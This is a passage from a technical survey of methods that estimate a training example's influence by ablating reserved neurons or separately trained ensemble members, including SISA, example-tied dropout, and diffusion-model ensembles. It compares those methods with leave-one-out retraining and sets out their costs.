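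*B* lacks the compensating 0.25 that training on *z*′ would have added. Assigning neurons in advance controls where an example's updates go, but not how those updates change the errors on other examples, and so what the model learns from them.

In this model, nothing leaks if *z*′ comes before *z*, because *B* is already 0.5 when training reaches *z*. In real training, however, the network returns to each example many times, so nearly every step comes after some step on *z*. With random masks, any other example shares about half its neurons with *z*, so almost every later step connects the two halves as *z*′ does here.

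The leak moves *B* away from the target of *z* rather than copying *z* into the other half, so *z* looks more influential on itself than it was. The same happens if *z* has a target of −1 instead, as a mislabelled example might. The first step then sets *A* to −0.5, the error on *z*′ is 1.5, and *B* ends at 0.75 instead of 0.5. It is unclear whether this holds in deep networks, because there the neurons in *m*(*z*) also help determine which features the others learn. If the effect were strong and consistent, the loss of BERT under flipped masks should have settled well above the test loss. It stayed close to the test loss, so the average leak into self-influence was probably small in that experiment.

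*Memorization Sinks* proves that a similar leak occurs under gradient masking, a related technique that lets the developer choose which parameters each example updates. Neurons that an example doesn't train can still contribute to the output and hence to the error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained networks with gradient masking, then ablated a chosen region to remove a capability.

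The proof considers a two-layer linear network in which only the second layer trains. One example updates a reserved block of weights, once, and all the others update the rest. After *N* further steps, the researchers delete the reserved block and compare the result with a network that never trained on the example:

$$\lVert f_d(x)-\hat f(x)\rVert_2\;\ge\;N\gamma(1-\gamma)^N c^2\lVert x\rVert_2$$

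Here *f*_d is the network after the deletion, *f̂* is the network that never trained on the example, *x* is an input, and γ is the step size. The constant *c* is the smallest similarity between any two inputs, which the proof assumes to be positive. The right-hand side is then greater than zero, so deleting the block never gives exactly the retrained network. As in the two-weight model, this is because the reserved weights change the output, which changes the updates to all the other weights.

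*Memorization Sinks* describes the discrepancy as growing with further training. The bound grows only for about 1/γ steps, or 100 steps when γ is 0.01, and then shrinks towards zero, so it does not show what happens to the discrepancy in a long run. An experiment on a language model supports the claim better, because removing the reserved neurons damaged the model's predictions on new text more and more as training went on.

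The leak also matters for testbeds that rely on masks. *LACUNA* (2026) trains language models on personal data while masks confine each group of updates to its own 5% of the parameters under study, so that researchers can check whether an unlearning method finds the right parameters. The masks determine which parameters the data updates directly, but if the two-weight example is any guide, training without the data would also change other parameters. Training separate components independently, so that no step connects them, would prevent the leak.

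### Scores with masks in every layer

In *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation*, Liu, Lin and Jaggi (2021) removed the more obvious leak by using turn-over dropout in every layer. For MNIST they used a network with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons, and for CIFAR-10 an 11-layer VGG network in which each mask switched off half the channels. Batch normalization could have been another leak, but the VGG network didn't use it.

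They scored the self-influence of every training example. On MNIST, most examples had low scores and a long tail had high ones, as Feldman's theory of memorization predicts. When they gave 20,000 of the 60,000 pictures random labels, those pictures scored higher than the rest. The scores therefore respond to labels that must be memorized. But a random label is a very strong signal, and a method can detect it without ranking ordinary pictures correctly.

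Liu and colleagues used the scores to divide the data into easy and difficult examples and then studied how networks learn each group. They did not check the scores against leave-one-out retraining, which they considered infeasible, but two of their experiments provide a rough check on the grouping. On MNIST, they trained without the difficult subset and concluded that a network's progress on those pictures comes from training on them, not merely from patterns it learns from easier ones. On CIFAR-10, they trained one network only on an easy subset and another only on a difficult subset of the same size. Training on the easy pictures barely improved accuracy on the difficult ones, whereas training on the difficult pictures substantially improved accuracy on the easy ones.

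This is expected if a high score means that a network cannot learn the example from the rest of the data. However, the evidence is about large groups of examples. Removing the whole difficult subset from training removes each picture along with any similar pictures in the subset, so the network may do worse on that picture than it would if only that picture were left out. The scores also describe the masked network, though Liu and colleagues use them as a proxy for an ordinary network's scores.

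### Example-tied dropout

Maini and colleagues developed example-tied dropout in the same study as their search for critical neurons. It divides the neurons in each layer into a shared part, which is always on, and a reserve for memorization. Each training example is assigned a fixed random selection of reserve neurons, and only those reserve neurons are on when the network trains on that example. At test time, the developer switches off the entire reserve.

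The shared neurons should learn whatever is useful for many examples, while each example's peculiarities should collect in the reserve neurons, which few other examples change. Maini and colleagues tested this with ResNet-9 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), again with 10% of the training labels wrong. The table gives accuracy before and after they switched off the reserve neurons. For mislabelled pictures, accuracy means predicting the wrong label used in training.

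| Dataset | Mislabelled training pictures | Clean training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

These figures are about as low as they could be, because a network that had never seen the wrong labels would still produce a few of them by accident. On CIFAR-10, the final network gets 17.3% of test pictures wrong. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would predict a randomly chosen wrong label 1.9% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.1% for MNIST and 1.2% for SVHN. So by this measure, switching off the reserve removes nearly all the effect of the mislabelled pictures on their own predictions.

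The result depends on the fixed link between examples and neurons. Maini and colleagues also trained networks with ordinary dropout and networks with most of their weights removed, at what they considered an equivalent level of sparsity. The networks with dropout learned 99.5% of the wrong labels, and those with weights removed learned 99.8%.

Accuracy on clean pictures fell, particularly on CIFAR-10, where it dropped by 9.1 points. Most of the clean pictures that the network no longer classified correctly were ambiguous, unusual, or wrongly labelled in the original dataset. Leave-one-out retraining would probably also change the predictions for many of these, since a network has to memorize them to get them right.

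### Why this does not isolate one example

Switching off the reserve removes the memorization of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures at once, whereas leave-one-out retraining removes one picture and the new network still memorizes the other 49,999. The two procedures may therefore agree about the removed picture but disagree about a query that depends on another unusual picture.

There are far fewer neurons than training examples, so the examples have to share them, and switching off the neurons assigned to one example would also affect others. If each CIFAR-10 picture uses a fifth of the reserved neurons, each reserved neuron trains on about 10,000 pictures, and switching it off would affect them all.

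It would also have poor isolation, because the shared neurons train on every example. Suppose that in the two-weight model *A* belongs to *z* and *B* is shared. A single step on *z* now raises both weights to 0.5. Switching off *A* leaves an output of 0.5, all of it due to *z*, whereas a model that never trained on *z* would output 0. This design trains the shared neurons on *z* directly, whereas in turn-over dropout an example influences the other half only indirectly.

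The results of Maini and colleagues contain evidence that the shared neurons retain something about individual pictures. With the reserve off, their CIFAR-10 network classified 90.8% of clean training pictures correctly but only 82.7% of test pictures. Both sets come from the same source, so a network that retained nothing specific about its training pictures should do about equally well on both. The gap was 8.1 points on CIFAR-10, 6.2 on SVHN and zero on MNIST.

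A larger shared part memorizes more. Maini and colleagues varied its size on CIFAR-10 while keeping the selection per example at 0.2. With the reserve off, accuracy on clean training pictures rose from 86.9% to 95.0% as the shared part grew from 10% to 60% of the neurons, and the share of wrong labels the network still predicted rose from 2.8% to 6.9%.

*Memorization Sinks* offers an explanation for why so few wrong labels survive, even though every step on a mislabelled picture also trains the shared neurons. Many examples reinforce what is useful to all of them, whereas a fact about one example is disrupted whenever the network trains on something else. In an ordinary network, the example is repeatedly learned and partly forgotten, and each return leaves new traces throughout the network. If the example has its own neurons, most other examples leave them alone, so the fact persists there.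 The error on the example then stays low, so the shared neurons learn less from it when it returns.

To test this, the researchers trained a language model in which a single text recurred every 40 steps. In an ordinary network, the loss on the text rose and fell sharply between appearances, even late in training. In a network with reserved neurons, the loss varied less and stayed lower.

They also compared the method with models trained without the repetitions, which is closer to a retraining check than anything Maini and colleagues did. They trained a 344-million-parameter model on 20,000 children's stories once each and another 100 stories 128 times each. An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories fell almost to zero. After the researchers switched off the reserve, the loss rose to roughly 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized the stories. About a third of the difference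 therefore remained, presumably in the shared neurons. Part of this remainder may be general knowledge gained from the repeated stories. On new stories, the model with its reserve off did better than the model trained without repetitions, so it had kept some benefit from data that the other model never had.

*Memorization Sinks* aims to stop a model from reproducing text while keeping what it learned from that text, and the method succeeds at this. However, it does not isolate an example's influence, because it deliberately preserves useful learning that retraining without the example would remove.

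### Patterns that many examples share

Example-tied dropout handles random wrong labels best. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) also tested it on corruptions with more structure. They corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures by giving them random wrong labels, swapping the labels of two classes, or adding a small visual trigger and giving every picture with the trigger the same label. Example-tied dropout worked well on the random labels and failed on the trigger. The network learned the same rule from all 1,000 pictures with the trigger, so it stored that rule in the shared neurons, along with everything else that many examples have in common.

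Averaged over the three corruptions, a network with its reserve off gave 57.0% of the corrupted pictures their true labels, compared with 35.3% for an ordinary network. Schoepf and colleagues also report 53.6% for retraining from scratch, but this doesn't show that example-tied dropout is better than retraining, because in most of those runs they assumed that the developer had found only some of the corrupted pictures, and the retrained network still learned from the rest.

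Deleting a single poisoned picture and retraining would change very little, because the model would still learn the trigger rule from the other 999. Example-tied dropout also fails to remove the rule, so its result here matches leave-one-out retraining but not retraining without the whole group. The dropout removes roughly what individual examples add to the rest of the data, which is why it works on pictures with high self-influence.

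Schoepf and colleagues' own method, REM, adds the reserve of new neurons after the network has been trained. The developer then trains the original part of the network to do badly on the known corrupted examples, and trains the enlarged network on all the data again. During this last stage, every known corrupted example uses the same selection of new neurons. Those neurons learn the pattern of the corruption, including much of the corruption from pictures that nobody has identified, and the developer discards those neurons afterward. REM restored the true label for 81.2% of corrupted pictures on average. When the developer knew of half the pictures with the trigger, the share of triggered pictures that received the planted label fell from 99.0% to about 10%, which is chance level. REM can do this only because it treats the corrupted examples as a group, so it cannot measure the effect of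 a single one.

### FairDropout

*FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025) applied example-tied dropout to networks that learn misleading shortcuts. Blond men make up only about 1% of the training pictures in CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. A network can therefore do well on average by using gender to predict hair colour, and memorize the blond men as exceptions. Nanfack and Belilovsky repeated Maini and colleagues' search in a ResNet-50, using 100 pictures of blond men and 100 of other people. They needed to switch off fewer neurons to flip the predictions for the blond men than for the others. In about 75% of cases, switching off those neurons improved the network's accuracy on the group it classified worst in the test data.

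They then trained networks with reserved neurons, usually placed after just one block of layers, and switched those neurons off at test time. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 69.1% with standard training to 75.6% on CelebA, and from 57.6% to 77.8% on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. The gains on three other datasets, of animal photographs, sentence pairs and chest X-rays, were between 2.0 and 3.9 points.

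The results depend heavily on the share of neurons that all examples use. With a selection of 0.1 per example, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 71.7% when 20% of the neurons were shared, but 56.1% when half were shared, well below the accuracy of standard training. Nanfack and Belilovsky acknowledge that they assumed, but did not test, that the shared neurons memorize less.

Better accuracy on blond men also doesn't show what the blond men in the training data contributed. Retraining without them would give the network even less evidence that men can be blond, so its accuracy on blond men would probably fall, whereas switching off the neurons reserved for memorization raised it. Nanfack and Belilovsky did not run the retraining experiment, but if accuracy did fall, the two methods would give opposite results on whether these examples help or hurt. Feldman and Zhang's deletions from CIFAR-100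 lowered test accuracy, which suggests that this might happen. The results would probably differ because memorizing the blond men hurts accuracy while the general pattern learned from them helps, and only retraining removes both.

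## Experiments that drop separately trained components

Reserving neurons for an example does not fully isolate its influence, because all the neurons still train together. A developer can avoid this problem by training several networks separately and combining them only after training. The example then does not affect the networks that never trained on it, so the developer can remove its influence by dropping or replacing the networks that did.

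### SISA

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, an early design of this kind for deleting people's data on request. The developer divides the data into non-overlapping shards and trains one network on each. The networks vote on every prediction. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the network whose shard contained it. Each network trains on its shard in slices, added one at a time, and the developer saves the weights before adding each slice, so retraining can resume from the last version saved before the network saw the example.

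Retraining only the network whose shard contained the example, with that example removed, amounts to leave-one-out retraining of the whole committee, because the other networks never trained on it. Dropping the network would be quicker, but with 20 shards it would also discard every other example in its shard, a twentieth of the data.

Networks trained on small shards are weaker. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy on two simple tasks. On ImageNet, the share of images whose correct class was among the top five guesses fell by 19.45 points, though transfer learning reduced the loss to about 2 points. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts the design to remove a whole class from a convolutional classifier.

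### Ablation Based Counterfactuals

Dai and Gifford wanted to remove any example without retraining. Their method, Ablation Based Counterfactuals, trains the networks on overlapping portions of the data, so dropping the networks that saw one example does not completely discard any other example.

The separately trained components are diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator. A diffusion model trains on pictures mixed with random noise and learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps.

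Dai and Gifford train several diffusion models of the same design and average their noise predictions at every step, so individual models can be dropped. Dai (2023) describes an earlier image generator that used several diffusion models in sequence, with only one model running at each step. Dropping one of those models would leave some steps undone.

Each example has its own binary code with one position per member, and member *i* trains on the example only if position *i* is 1. Every code has the same number of 1s. To remove an example, the researcher drops every member that trained on it, averages the remaining members, and generates the picture again from the same starting noise.

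Four members with two ones per code allow six codes. The last column of this table shows how each example is affected by removing example A, which leaves only members 3 and 4.

| Example | Code | Members that trained on it | Remaining members that trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1, 2 | 0 of 2 |
| B | 1010 | 1, 3 | 1 of 2 |
| C | 1001 | 1, 4 | 1 of 2 |
| D | 0110 | 2, 3 | 1 of 2 |
| E | 0101 | 2, 4 | 1 of 2 |
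| F | 0011 | 3, 4 | 2 of 2 |

Every example except A keeps at least one member. Dai and Gifford prove that this always happens if all codes are distinct and have the same number of ones. Let *M*(*s*) be the set of members that trained on example *s*. Under these conditions, for any two examples *s* and *t*, some member of *M*(*t*) is not in *M*(*s*), so dropping all of *M*(*s*) never drops all of *M*(*t*).

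The codes have the same number of ones, so *M*(*s*) and *M*(*t*) have the same size. If every member of *M*(*t*) were also in *M*(*s*), the two sets would be equal, and *s* and *t* would have the same code. This contradicts the assumption that all codes are distinct.

This argument works only if all the codes have the same number of ones. If *t* had the code 1100 and *s* had 1110, removing *s* would drop both members that trained on *t*.

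In most of their experiments, Dai and Gifford used ensembles of 22 members, each trained on about half the data. The ensembles generated pictures of roughly the same quality as those from single diffusion models trained on all the data. By a standard quality measure, the ensembles tended to do worse than single models on small training sets and better on large ones.

### Exact isolation without selectivity

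Isolation is exact in this design because the remaining members never shared a gradient step with a member that trained on the removed example.

The guarantee covers only what Dai and Gifford trained in this way. For larger pictures, their diffusion models work on versions compressed by a separate network, called an autoencoder. Many of these ensembles use the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and they note that it may have been trained on some of the same pictures. They therefore trained another autoencoder on separate photographs for some of the ensembles.

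Selectivity does not hold, because removing one example can change how much influence another has. Suppose an ensemble has 16 members and each example is used to train eight of them, or 50%. If two examples have *k* members in common, dropping the members trained on the first leaves eight, of which 8 − *k* were trained on the second.

Dai and Gifford trained ensembles of this size on 384 pictures. A researcher who assigns codes at random from the 12,870 with eight ones can calculate how many of the other 383 pictures to expect at each value of *k*.

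| Members in common, *k* | Remaining members that trained on the second picture | Share (50% before) | Expected number of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 2 |
| 2 | 6 of 8 | 75% | 23 |
| 3 | 5 of 8 | 62.5% | 93 |
| 4 | 4 of 8 | 50% | 146 |
| 5 | 3 of 8 | 37.5% | 93 |
| 6 | 2 of 8 | 25% | 23 |
| 7 | 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 2 |

The average share stays at about 50%, but the shares of most pictures rise or fall. Removing one picture therefore also reweights the others, by amounts that depend on arbitrary codes. This matters if the training set contains a near-copy of the removed picture. If seven members trained on both, removing one picture nearly removes the other as well, and the generated picture may change a great deal. If only one member trained on both, seven of the eight remaining members trained on the near-copy, and the generated picture may hardly change. Training a second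 ensemble on the same data with the codes reshuffled could show how large this effect is.

Choosing the codes more carefully cannot solve the problem for a large dataset. The share would stay at 50% for every picture only if every two codes had exactly four ones in common. Fisher's inequality, a result in combinatorics, limits the number of codes with a constant overlap to the number of members. Sixteen members could then handle at most 16 pictures, which would save no training runs over retraining once for each picture.

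The ablated ensemble is also only half the size of one retrained without the example. At a single denoising step, let *A* be the average prediction of the eight members that never saw the example, and *B* the average prediction of the eight that did. Let *B*′ be what the second group would predict if the researcher had trained it without the example. For the same noisy picture, the predictions are

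$$\text{full: }\frac{A+B}{2}\qquad \text{ablated: }A\qquad \text{retrained: }\frac{A+B'}{2}$$

Ablation therefore changes the prediction by (*A* − *B*)/2, and retraining changes it by (*B*′ − *B*)/2. The gap between them is

$$\frac{A-B}{2}-\frac{B'-B}{2}=\frac{A-B'}{2}$$

The removed example influences neither *A* nor *B*′, so the gap comes entirely from differences between two groups of networks that trained on different selections of the other examples, with different random choices. If the example had no effect on the second group, *B*′ would equal *B* and the retraining effect would be zero, but ablation would still change the prediction by (*A* − *B*)/2. Such differences can also build up over the 50 steps that Dai and Gifford used to generate a picture.

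### Differential ablation

Removing each example in turn means generating the picture again each time, which is slow for a large training set. Dai and Gifford therefore also developed an approximation, differential ablation. They give each member *f*ᵢ a weight *c*ᵢ, so that the ensemble's prediction for an input *x* is

$$(f\cdot c)(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i f_i(x)$$

When every weight is 1, this is the full ensemble. When half the weights are 0 and the other half are 2, it is an ensemble with half its members dropped. Let *G*(*c*) be the picture that the ensemble generates with weights *c*, starting from fixed noise, and let *u* be the list of all ones. Then

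$$G(c)\approx G(u)+J\,(c-u)$$

where the matrix *J* has one column per member, showing how each pixel would change if that member's weight increased slightly. Once the researcher has calculated *J* for a picture, predicting the effect of any removal takes one multiplication. The predicted change is the sum of the columns for the members that stay minus the sum of the columns for those that go.

This extends a slope measured at the full ensemble to weights of 0 and 2, which is a large step. Dai and Gifford compared the predictions with exact ablation on all their main ensembles and concluded that the approximation was accurate. Another of their results suggests that the two methods can rank training pictures quite differently. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, they listed the eight training pictures that looked most similar and the eight whose removal had the largest effect, out of 384.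 The two lists shared at least one picture in 272 cases with exact ablation and in 838 with the approximation.

The higher number means that the approximation often picked different pictures from the method it approximates. This may be because dropping half the ensemble sends the generation process down a different path, whereas a slope describes only small changes to the original path. The higher number does not mean that differential ablation is more accurate, since a training picture can look similar without having had much effect.

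### The effect of a single removal in larger training sets

Dai and Gifford test whether any one part of the training data was responsible for a generated picture. A part can be one image, all the photographs of one celebrity, or all the works of one artist. They remove each part in turn, generate the picture again, and record the largest distance between the original and any new version. They call this distance the counterfactual radius.

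In August 2026, Dai and Gifford published results for 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and 162,770 images (*Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*). The average radius shrank as the training set grew, roughly following a power law. On logarithmic scales, training set size accounted for 85% of the variation between ensembles when they measured distance pixel by pixel, and 59% when they used a model that compares image content. The decline is more notable because a larger training set usually also offers more parts to remove, which by itself should make the largest effect bigger.

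To test whether the radius declined because a single image is a smaller fraction of a larger training set, Dai and Gifford divided MNIST into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, so that each removal always took about 1% of the data. The radius still shrank as the training set grew from 256 to 8,192 images. It also shrank when they trained for the same number of epochs on the small and large sets.

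These two checks don't rule out another explanation. Networks trained on more data probably resemble each other more, which would bring *A* and *B* closer together. Dropping half an ensemble would then change the picture less, even if no example's own influence had changed. Retraining avoids this problem. The radius also shrank when Dai and Gifford retrained ordinary diffusion models without each image, though the work involved limited them to comparing training sets of 256 and 1,024 images.

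In one test, Dai and Gifford generated 3,731 pictures of handwritten digits, and 14 of them stayed identical, pixel for pixel, after every possible removal. They call such pictures unattributable. They used digits in which every pixel is either black or white, because tiny differences in shade would otherwise make an exact match almost impossible.

Each removal in this test took out a group of images rather than a single one. Dai and Gifford randomly divided 59,984 training digits into 190 groups of about 316, and trained each of 20 members on about a tenth of the data. There are 190 ways to choose two members out of 20, so with the same number of members trained on each group, each pair of members must correspond to one group. The 14 digits are therefore those that stay the same whichever two members the researcher drops. No single training image can be a necessary cause of these digits,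 because some removal drops both members that trained on it. But each removal leaves 18 of the 20 members, which is a much milder change than dropping half the ensemble.

The same method can test the common practice of crediting a generated picture to the training picture it most resembles. Dai and Gifford find the most similar training picture, remove it along with any others from the same person or artist, and generate the picture again. If the new version still most resembles the removed picture, that picture cannot have been responsible for the resemblance. Some matches will survive or disappear for unrelated reasons, such as the smaller ensemble, so they divide the rate at which matches survive removing the matched picture by the rate at which they survive removing a random one.

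The rate of false credit rose with the size of the training set. In an ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks, one generated picture most resembled a fifteenth-century painting possibly by Robert Campin, and removing Campin's works changed the generated picture substantially. In an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, a generated landscape most resembled a view by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's works left the generated landscape largely unchanged.

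Dai and Gifford concluded in 2024 that unattributable pictures undermine the foundation of leave-one-out analysis for models trained on large datasets. Their 2026 conclusion is narrower. They consider it practically impossible to trace the output of current commercial diffusion models to a single image, person or artist, but they do not rule out tracing it to larger groups. They acknowledge exceptions, since earlier research found that models trained on about a billion images reproduce a training image almost exactly around once in a million generations. Their own largest training set was thousands of times smaller than a billion images, so their conclusion about commercial models is an extrapolation.

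They suggest that the explanation is redundancy, meaning that many training images teach the same features, so the model can do without any one of them, as with *a* and *a*′ in the three-neuron model. If so, every image can correctly have a leave-one-out value near zero, even though the picture depends entirely on the training data as a whole.

### One component for each source

In November 2026, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, published a design that removes training data without leaving a smaller ensemble than retraining would. They start with a finished image generator, freeze its weights, and train one separate component for each source of data, such as an artist's portfolio. Each component is a LoRA, a compact set of changes to the frozen model's weights. To generate a picture from a prompt, the system adds the components to the base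 model in proportions that depend on the prompt:

$$\theta_S=\theta_0+\sum_{g\in S}w_g\,\Delta\theta_g$$

Here *S* is the set of available sources, θ₀ is the base model's weights, Δθ*_g* is the component for source *g*, and *w_g* is its proportion. To remove a source, the developer deletes its component and recalculates the proportions for the rest.

Murata and colleagues call a removal exact if the resulting model generates the same picture as a model built without the source from the start, for every prompt and every choice of random numbers. They prove that three conditions are sufficient:

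1. Everything that the sources share, including the base model and all settings, stays the same whichever sources are present.
2. Each component depends only on its own source's data, the shared settings, and random numbers assigned to that source.
3. A fixed rule generates the picture using only the components of the sources that are present, and the order of the components makes no difference.

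The first two conditions imply that rebuilding the model without a source would produce the same remaining components that the developer already has. The third implies that the same rule then acts on those components, so it generates the same picture.

The proportions are hard to choose. Equal proportions satisfy the conditions but don't depend on the prompt. A selector trained on all the sources can identify which ones suit a prompt, but it still reflects an artist's data after the developer deletes that artist's component. The selector learns to tell each source from all the others, so what it learns about one artist depends partly on the rest.

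Murata and colleagues tested such a selector by removing a source and comparing the selector's pictures with those from a selector retrained without that source. The proportions differed for every picture. When the removed source was irrelevant to the prompt, the pictures differed by an average of 0.026 on a scale of visual difference. Removing an irrelevant source under one of their exact rules changed the pictures by only 0.019, so the selector's error was larger than the effect a researcher would want to measure. Even calculating a background average over the captions of all the sources caused an error of 0.040.

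Their own rule, Relevance Soup, has each component carry what it needs to score a prompt by itself. The system splits the prompt into parts, such as single words, and compares each part with the captions in each source's data. The comparison gives each source a score for each part, and the source's share of that part is

$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{score of this source}}{w_0+\text{total score of all available sources}}$$

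The constant *w*₀ reserves a share for the base model alone. Each source's proportion is its largest share of any part. An improved version stops a source that already matches one word from competing for the rest of the prompt. It also discards conflicting changes when it adds the components together.

They tested these rules with nine sources of synthetic pictures: four invented artists and five invented characters. Each prompt named a character in a setting that two of the artists had depicted, and a picture counted as a success only if it showed both the character and the style of one of those two artists.

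| How the system combines sources | Removal exact? | Successful pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Equal proportions | yes | 0% |
| A language model assigns sources to keywords | yes | 26% |
| Relevance Soup | yes | 50% |
| Relevance Soup, improved version | yes | 64% |
| One component trained on all the data | no | 21% |

Automatic judges decided which pictures succeeded. One of the researchers checked 200 pictures blind, and the judge that identified the characters agreed with the researcher in an estimated 85% of cases.

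Murata and colleagues also checked exactness directly. For each of seven rules, they carried out 72 removals and compared each result with a model assembled separately from the remaining components alone. The two models' images were bit-for-bit identical every time. This test confirms the third condition, because it reused the stored components instead of retraining them. The second condition follows from how the components were trained.

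### Deleting a component and rebuilding the model

With this design, researchers can also compare ablation with rebuilding in the same system, without approximating either. Deleting a component while holding the other proportions fixed is an ablation, and recalculating the proportions after the deletion gives exactly the model that rebuilding would produce. Murata and colleagues did both with Relevance Soup. For some tests they added "twins", sources nearly identical to an existing character.

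| Source removed | What the judges looked for | Found after rebuilding | Found after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The named character | the character | 0% | 0% |
| One of two twins | the character | 75% | 3% |
| Both twins | the character | 0% | 0% |
| An artist who covered the setting | the character and a suitable style | 66% | 37% |
| An irrelevant source | the character and a suitable style | 61% | 61% |

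The two methods agree unless another source can take the removed one's place. Suppose that each twin scores 300 for the character's name, no other source scores anything, and *w*₀ is 30, as it was in the experiment. Each twin then has a share of 300/(300 + 300 + 30), or 0.48. If the developer deletes one twin and recalculates, the other's share rises to 300/330, or 0.91, which is enough to draw the character. Under ablation, the other's share stays at 0.48, which is usually not enough.

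Isolation is exact in this system and neither method makes an estimation error, so this difference comes from compensation. Ablation would lead a researcher to conclude that each twin was necessary, while rebuilding would suggest that neither was. The researcher would have to remove both twins to see how much the picture depends on the pair.

However, the remaining sources can compensate only by receiving larger proportions. Their components never change, because the second condition forbids any component from depending on another source's data. In an ordinary network, all examples train the same weights, and each one changes what the network learns from the others. The design achieves exact removal by preventing that interaction, so its results do not show what removing an example from an ordinary network would do. Murata and colleagues state that their guarantee does not extend to a model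 trained jointly on all sources.

It also does not cover the data used to train the base model. If those data included an artist's pictures, their influence remains after the artist's component is deleted, and it is also present in the rebuilt model that the definition uses for comparison. The removed source may also have affected the shared settings, since Murata and colleagues chose constants such as *w*₀ with all the sources present. When they chose the constants again after each of 17 different removals from the image generator, they got the same values in 14 cases.

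The guarantee also applies to whole sources. Each component trains on all the pictures in one portfolio, so removing one picture exactly requires retraining that component without it. Treating every picture as its own source would avoid the retraining, but each component would then train on only one picture.

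## What each method costs

Measuring the influence of every training example by leave-one-out retraining takes at least one training run per example. Designs that prepare for ablation during training take between one run and a few dozen, but they have drawbacks that the number of runs doesn't reflect.

### Training runs, storage and forward passes

Suppose a researcher wants to measure the influence of each of *N* training examples on each of *Q* queries, using one seed. A forward pass is one run of a network on one input.

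| Method | Training runs | Networks to store | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | *N* + 1 | *N* + 1 | (*N* + 1)*Q* |
| Turn-over dropout | 1 | 1 | 2*NQ* |
| Ensemble of *n* classifiers with binary codes | *n* | *n* | *nQ* |

Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the total training work for retraining grows with the square of the dataset's size, because a larger dataset means both more runs and longer ones. Ten times as many examples take a hundred times as much work with retraining, but only ten times as much with turn-over dropout.

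Retrained networks also need a lot of storage, unless the researcher knows the queries in advance and can delete each network after running the queries on it. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) describes a small classifier with 1.97 million weights. At four bytes per weight, 50,001 copies would fill 394 gigabytes, and 22 copies would fill less than 0.2 gigabytes.

Turn-over dropout needs about twice as many forward passes as retraining. For each training example, it runs the query through two halves of the network, while retraining runs it through one retrained network and reuses a single pass through the full network for every comparison. Turn-over dropout can still be faster than influence functions. Kobayashi and colleagues took 35 seconds to score 10,000 training examples for one query with BERT, while an earlier study took 10 minutes to do the same with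 influence functions on the same type of graphics processor (GPU). The two groups used different programs, so the 17-fold difference is approximate. At 35 seconds per 10,000 pairs, scoring all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures for all 10,000 test pictures would take 20 days, although a small image classifier should be faster than BERT.

When an ensemble averages the outputs of its classifiers, the researcher can run the query through each classifier once and save the *n* outputs. To remove an example, the researcher then only has to average the saved outputs of the classifiers that did not train on it. This shortcut does not work for Dai and Gifford's image generators, because each denoising step starts from the result of the previous one.

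### How many members an ensemble needs

If half the positions in each of Dai and Gifford's binary codes are ones, the number of available codes for *n* members is

$$\binom{n}{n/2}=\frac{n!}{(n/2)!\,(n/2)!}$$

There are 2ⁿ binary codes of length *n* in total. Sorting them by their number of ones, from 0 to *n*, gives *n* + 1 groups. The group with *n*/2 ones is the largest, so it must contain at least the average number of codes per group:

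$$\frac{2^n}{n+1}\;\le\;\binom{n}{n/2}\;\le\;2^n$$

The upper limit means *N* examples need at least log₂*N* members, and the lower limit means *n* members are enough whenever *n* − log₂(*n* + 1) ≥ log₂*N*. The required number of members therefore grows logarithmically with the number of examples, and each extra member nearly doubles the number of examples the ensemble can handle.

An ensemble of 16 members allows 12,870 codes, and one of 22 allows 705,432. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, slightly more than the 48,620 codes that 18 members allow, so its ensemble needs at least 19. With an odd number of members, each code has one more zero than ones. A billion examples would need 33 members.

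Dai and Gifford trained their ensemble of 16 members on 384 pictures, though 11 members would have provided enough codes for that many. The matching retraining experiment took 385 models.

### When ablation costs more than retraining

Dai and Gifford also compare the total time needed to generate *Q* pictures and repeat each one without every source of data in turn. Let *T* be the time to train one model, *t* the time to generate one picture with one model, and *N* the number of sources. Leaving out constant factors, which is what the *O* means, the times are

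$$\text{retraining: } O(NT+QNt)$$

$$\text{ablation: } O(T\log N+QNt\log N)$$

Ablation needs far less training, but generating each picture takes longer because several members have to run at every step. With enough pictures, the extra generation time exceeds the training time saved.

Suppose an ensemble has 22 members. Removing a source leaves 11 of them, so an ablated picture takes about 11*t* to generate, compared with *t* for a retrained model. For each source, ablation saves roughly one training run, *T*, and adds 10*t* per picture. The two methods therefore take the same time when *Q*, the number of pictures per source, is about *T*/(10*t*). If training takes a day and generating a picture takes a second, *Q* is about 8,640.

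By the time ablation needs more computing than retraining, either method will have taken longer than training *N* models. With 50,000 sources and a day per training run, that is 137 years of computing. Retraining is therefore the faster choice only for someone who has enough computing to train all those models. For classifiers with averaged outputs, ablation never needs more computing than retraining, because the ensemble needs only *n* passes per query.

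Differential ablation, the linear approximation, reduces the generation time:

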